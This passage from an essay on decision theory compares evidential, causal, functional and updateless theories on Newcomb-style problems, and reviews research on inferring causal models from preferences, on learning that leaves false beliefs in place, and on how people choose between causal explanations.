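Earlier graphs of the problem had a node for the agent's disposition, which did much the same work. The new graphs add such nodes systematically, so one can describe a decision theory by which node it uses and whether it conditions or intervenes there. With a 99% accurate predictor, and p for the probability of the million before the choice:

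| Operation | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the choice (EDT) | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Intervene on the choice (CDT) | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| Intervene on the decision rule | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Setting the rule changes the prediction, as setting the disposition did in those earlier graphs, but setting the choice does not. The first and third operations give the same figures, but only the third represents the agent as influencing the prediction.

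Theories also differ in whether the agent conditions on what she has observed. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects her to take one box on seeing the million. Under both EDT and CDT, she conditions on the million she sees and takes both boxes. An agent who picks the best rule without conditioning on the million takes one box when she sees it, and still collects the $1,000 when it is missing. MacDermott and colleagues call theories that recommend this updateless. People who follow an updateless rule win $990,010 on average, compared with $11,000 for followers of ordinary EDT or CDT.

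Functional decision theory (FDT) is updateless, and it also uses a different kind of graph. In an ordinary causal graph of a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a program, the shared source code is a common cause of both players' rules, so changing one player's rule leaves the other's alone. FDT uses a "logical-causal" graph, in which the copy's rule depends on the agent's own. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories:

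| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT that conditions on observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The theories also differ in the data they need. A follower of EDT can get her probabilities by watching similar agents in the same situation. A follower of CDT needs an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor can't foresee. A follower of updateless CDT needs an experiment that randomly assigns decision rules instead. Nobody yet knows what experiment would reveal the effects of a logical intervention, so a follower of FDT has no known way to get the data she needs. MacDermott and colleagues suggest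 using updateless EDT instead. It needs only correlations, and seems to disagree with FDT only in problems like the smoking gene, which some philosophers doubt are well defined.

Decision rules also remove a paradox from the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor forecasts the agent's act, and that she takes one box if and only if the million is missing. Any prediction it makes will be wrong, so nobody can stipulate that it is accurate. The graph contains a cycle, since the act and the prediction depend on each other. If the prediction instead depends on what her rule prescribes when she sees the million, the cycle disappears.

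The new graphs still don't settle which node an agent sets when she deliberates. A two-boxer can accept every arrow in the graph of Newcomb's problem and reply that, by the time she chooses, her rule has already affected the prediction.

### Inferring causal beliefs from preferences

All these calculations start from a given causal model. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) ask whether one could infer an agent's causal model from her preferences, as Savage inferred probabilities and utilities.

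The acts in their theory are interventions, which set one or more variables, and conditional instructions of the form "if this is the case, do A, otherwise do B". Suppose that on a clear day, with high pressure and a high barometer reading, someone can do one of the following:

- push the needle down
- push the needle down and also, by some other means, keep the sky clear
- push the needle down and also bring on a storm

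If she likes clear skies, is indifferent between the first two and prefers both to the third, she must think the sky would stay clear if she pushed the needle and did nothing else. Halpern and Piermont use this test throughout. The agent believes an intervention leads to Z = z if she is indifferent to also setting Z to z.

They prove that five axioms are necessary and sufficient for her preferences to fit a causal model, a probability distribution over background factors and a utility function, such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility:

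1. **Cancellation.** If two lists of acts prescribe the same interventions equally often in every situation, she can't prefer every act on one list to its partner on the other.
2. **Model uniqueness.** Given the background factors, she treats at most one complete description of the world as relevant to her choices.
3. **Definiteness.** Every intervention leads to some value of every other variable.
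4. **Centredness.** Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.
5. **Recursivity.** No variable influences itself through a circle of other variables.

The second axiom implies that the agent is sure of the equations and uncertain only about the background factors. Someone who can't decide whether smoking causes cancer fits the theory only if one adds a background factor that specifies which mechanism is at work. The third axiom resembles Stalnaker's assumption that every act has a definite outcome, so an untossed coin fits the theory only if some background factor already determines how it would land. The list of variables is fixed in advance, and the theory covers only single choices. Halpern and Piermont expect series of choices to be harder to handle. The order in which one sets two variables makes no difference in a causal model, but it can if one supposes each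 change by moving to the "closest" possible world, as Lewis did.

Her preferences may also fit more than one causal model. If she doesn't care whether it storms, she will be indifferent among all three acts with the barometer, and nobody can tell from her choices what she thinks the needle does. The model is unique only under a stronger version of the third axiom, which requires that exactly one value pass the test. So although the theory represents her counterfactual module and her values separately, how much of the module others can recover from her choices depends on her values.

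The theorem's most important assumption for the dispute between EDT and CDT is that acts are interventions, meaning ways of setting variables. Because the theorem covers only an agent's preferences among interventions, it does not settle whether she should treat her own choice in front of a predictor as one. A one-boxer and a two-boxer could therefore both satisfy all five axioms.

### Success in altered environments

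An agent's causal beliefs can also show in how well it copes when its environment changes. Richens and Everitt proved a theorem about this in 2024. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) summarise it in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* as showing that any agent that generalises well across a family of counterfactual data-generating processes must have learned a causal model of the relevant variables, at least implicitly. A data-generating process is the system that produces the agent's observations, and a counterfactual one is that system with some of its workings altered.

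The barometer example shows why such success requires causal knowledge. Suppose the needle is low on 20% of mornings, and a storm follows on 80% of those mornings and 5% of the others. Storms then occur on 20% of days. Suppose also that carrying an umbrella lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit and getting soaked lowers it by 4, so the umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of a storm is above 25%. In ordinary conditions, the agent does best by carrying it when the needle is low, and needs only correlations to know this.

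Now a child pushes the needle down every morning, and the agent knows it. The chance of a storm is still 20% each day, so the agent should leave the umbrella at home, which loses 0.8 units on average, while carrying it loses 1. If the needle caused storms, the chance would be 80% and the agent should take the umbrella every day. The ordinary correlations are the same in both cases, so an agent that makes the right choice here must rely on more than the correlations.

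An observer can even work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the child interferes on only a share t of mornings, chosen at random, and the agent can't tell which. When the needle is low, the agent should stop carrying the umbrella once t is above about 69%. Somebody who knew the ordinary frequencies and how bad each outcome was for the agent could find this switching point by watching it, and calculate that pushing the needle down leaves the chance of a storm at 20%. If the agent's choices were slightly worse than the best possible, both the switching point and the estimate would be less exact.

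The result assumes that the agent does well even when its environment changes, because an agent that does well only in ordinary weather may know nothing about what causes storms. It also assumes that the changes affect which choice is best. If carrying an umbrella had no downside, an agent could carry one every day and do perfectly in every environment without knowing anything about barometers. The result doesn't apply to variables that make no difference to the task.

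Ambuehl and colleagues conclude from the theorem that good decisions often require a causal model. That seems right, but it doesn't refute evidentialists who use a fuller correlational model. Their model could include a variable for whether the child pushed the needle, and the agent could condition on it. P(storm | low, pushed) is 20%, which is all the agent needs. But a correlational model with such a variable for every possible interference would contain the same information as a causal model. The theorem makes it harder to claim that an agent can do without this information. It doesn't settle which probabilities should guide a choice that someone has predicted.

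### When feedback leaves a false belief in place

An agent that copes with every change must have a causal model, but it may not learn one from ordinary experience. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies an agent who isn't sure which causal model is true, intervenes in each period, observes some of the results and updates her beliefs. She cares about future periods, so she may choose an act partly for what she will learn from it. She also has fallback beliefs for results she had considered impossible.

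An act and a set of beliefs form a steady state when the act is the best one given those beliefs, counting the value of what the agent might learn from it, and its actual results leave the beliefs unchanged. The agent then has no reason to do anything else, so she repeats the act indefinitely.

One of their examples is an invented tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun would not rise otherwise. They expect a utility of 9 if they perform the ritual and 0 if they don't. The sun rises each morning, as both their model and the true one predict. Skipping the ritual once would show them that they were wrong, but they are certain of their model, so they expect to learn nothing from skipping it.

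In their other main example, the governor of a colony in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects this to eliminate the snakes, for a utility of −1, compared with −2 if he does nothing. Instead, people breed cobras for the money, some escape, and the utility is −5. His model can't explain the increase, so he adopts a better one and withdraws the bounty. The governor is as certain as the tribe, but his mistaken belief leads him to take the one action that would reveal the mistake.

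If nothing in the environment is random and the true model is among those the agent could switch to, her behaviour eventually reaches a steady state. There are finitely many models, and she discards at least one each time her beliefs change, so her beliefs can change only finitely many times. Her final beliefs may still be wrong, as in the ritual example.

When outcomes are random, an agent's behaviour may never settle. Suppose she can go left or right and considers two models. In the first, going right succeeds 75% of the time and going left 50%, and in the second these figures are reversed. In fact, both directions succeed 50% of the time. While she goes right, her results fit the second model better. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, her odds on the second model increase about tenfold. Eventually she switches to going left, but then her results fit the first model better, so she keeps switching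 forever. Neither model ever becomes impossible, so she never falls back on the true model.

Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent who suspects she has overlooked something but can't say what. She gives each act some probability of surprising her and assigns a value to being surprised. This makes her more willing to experiment when her known options are poor. It might not help the tribe, because they are quite satisfied with the ritual.

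These results weaken the idea that an agent can check her counterfactual module against experience. She observes only the results of the acts she performs, and her existing beliefs determine which acts those are. The model also treats every act as an intervention, so it covers mistakes about what causes what. It doesn't cover the difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where someone could know all the causes and still not know which probability to use.

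### How people choose between causal explanations

Economists have tested how well people pick a causal model when they have only correlations. *Choosing between Causal Interpretations* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2024) gives the example of parents deciding whether to pay for a more prestigious university. Its graduates earn more, but this may be because it teaches them more or because it admits more able students. Comparing graduates of equal ability would help distinguish the two explanations.

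In the experiments, subjects decided how much to spend on an action that might raise a bonus. They did this by picking one of two or three "advisors", each with a causal graph, a recommended amount and a promised payoff. For instance, one advisor recommended spending 8 francs because each extra unit of the action would raise the bonus by 0.80 francs. Two other variables, a number of circles and a number of squares, could be causes, effects or intermediate steps. Only one graph in each round was correct. Subjects could open charts showing how any two variables were correlated, overall and with a third variable held fixed. They earned the bonus minus the cost of the action in one randomly selected round.

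Two experiments used university students. A third used a simpler version, with three variables instead of four, and a sample from the general population of the United States. Ambuehl and Thysen estimated how many people used each method of choosing:

| | Students | US general population |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently picked the correct graph | Nearly 40% | 5% |
| Used overall correlations but not conditional ones | 15% | 20% |
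| Made no effective use of the correlations | 45% | 75% |

Many of the others chose based on the advice itself. About 15% of students and over 40% of the general sample favoured the advisor who promised the most, while 30% of students and 40% of the general sample favoured the one who recommended spending the least. Among students, 23% preferred more complicated graphs and 10% preferred simpler ones. In the general sample, one treatment made people open the charts 13 percentage points more often, but the share who were consistently correct stayed at 5%, so the difficulty seems to lie in interpreting the charts.

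Other experiments show that even people who know the causal graph don't always reason as it implies. Ambuehl and colleagues review many in which people violate the Causal Markov Condition by letting one effect of a known cause change their estimate of another. Park and Sloman gave subjects causes with two effects, such as living in Africa, which leads people to wear sunglasses and long sleeves. In one version, people wore both because of intense sunlight, and in another they wore the sleeves to protect against malaria. Across several such examples, learning that one effect was absent lowered the average estimate for the other from 75.8 to 66.5 when the two shared a mechanism, but only from 75.1 to 72.0 when they didn't. Subjects may have concluded that something had blocked the shared mechanism, a sensible inference that would mean their own graph had an extra node. But subjects in other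 experiments made similar errors with abstract variables, so this probably doesn't explain every case.

We can't use the advisor experiments to decide whether to condition or intervene, because nothing in the true systems influenced the action. There were no arrows into the action to delete, so the correlation between action and bonus already measured the causal effect. Followers of EDT and CDT who knew the correct graph would have picked the same advisor in every round. People who picked the wrong one were mistaken about the facts or didn't try to find them out, which is a poor basis for choice under either rule.

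An experiment on the dispute would have to test how people understand their own choices. Waldmann and Hagmayer had found that people distinguish seeing an event from producing it when they make predictions. Hagmayer and Sloman argued in 2009 that people also think of their own choices as interventions. If so, most people already hold the view of choice that, on Glymour and Meek's account, leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although many philosophers would still take only one.

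A finding of this kind could explain why two-boxing appeals to people, but it couldn't show that they should do it. Treating a choice as an intervention is usually harmless in everyday decisions, because nobody has predicted the choice and its causes affect the outcome only through the choice itself. With a reliable predictor, the same habit may lead someone to believe falsely that her choice is independent of whatever the predictor examined. A survey of how people choose can't settle whether she should set this dependence aside when deciding.
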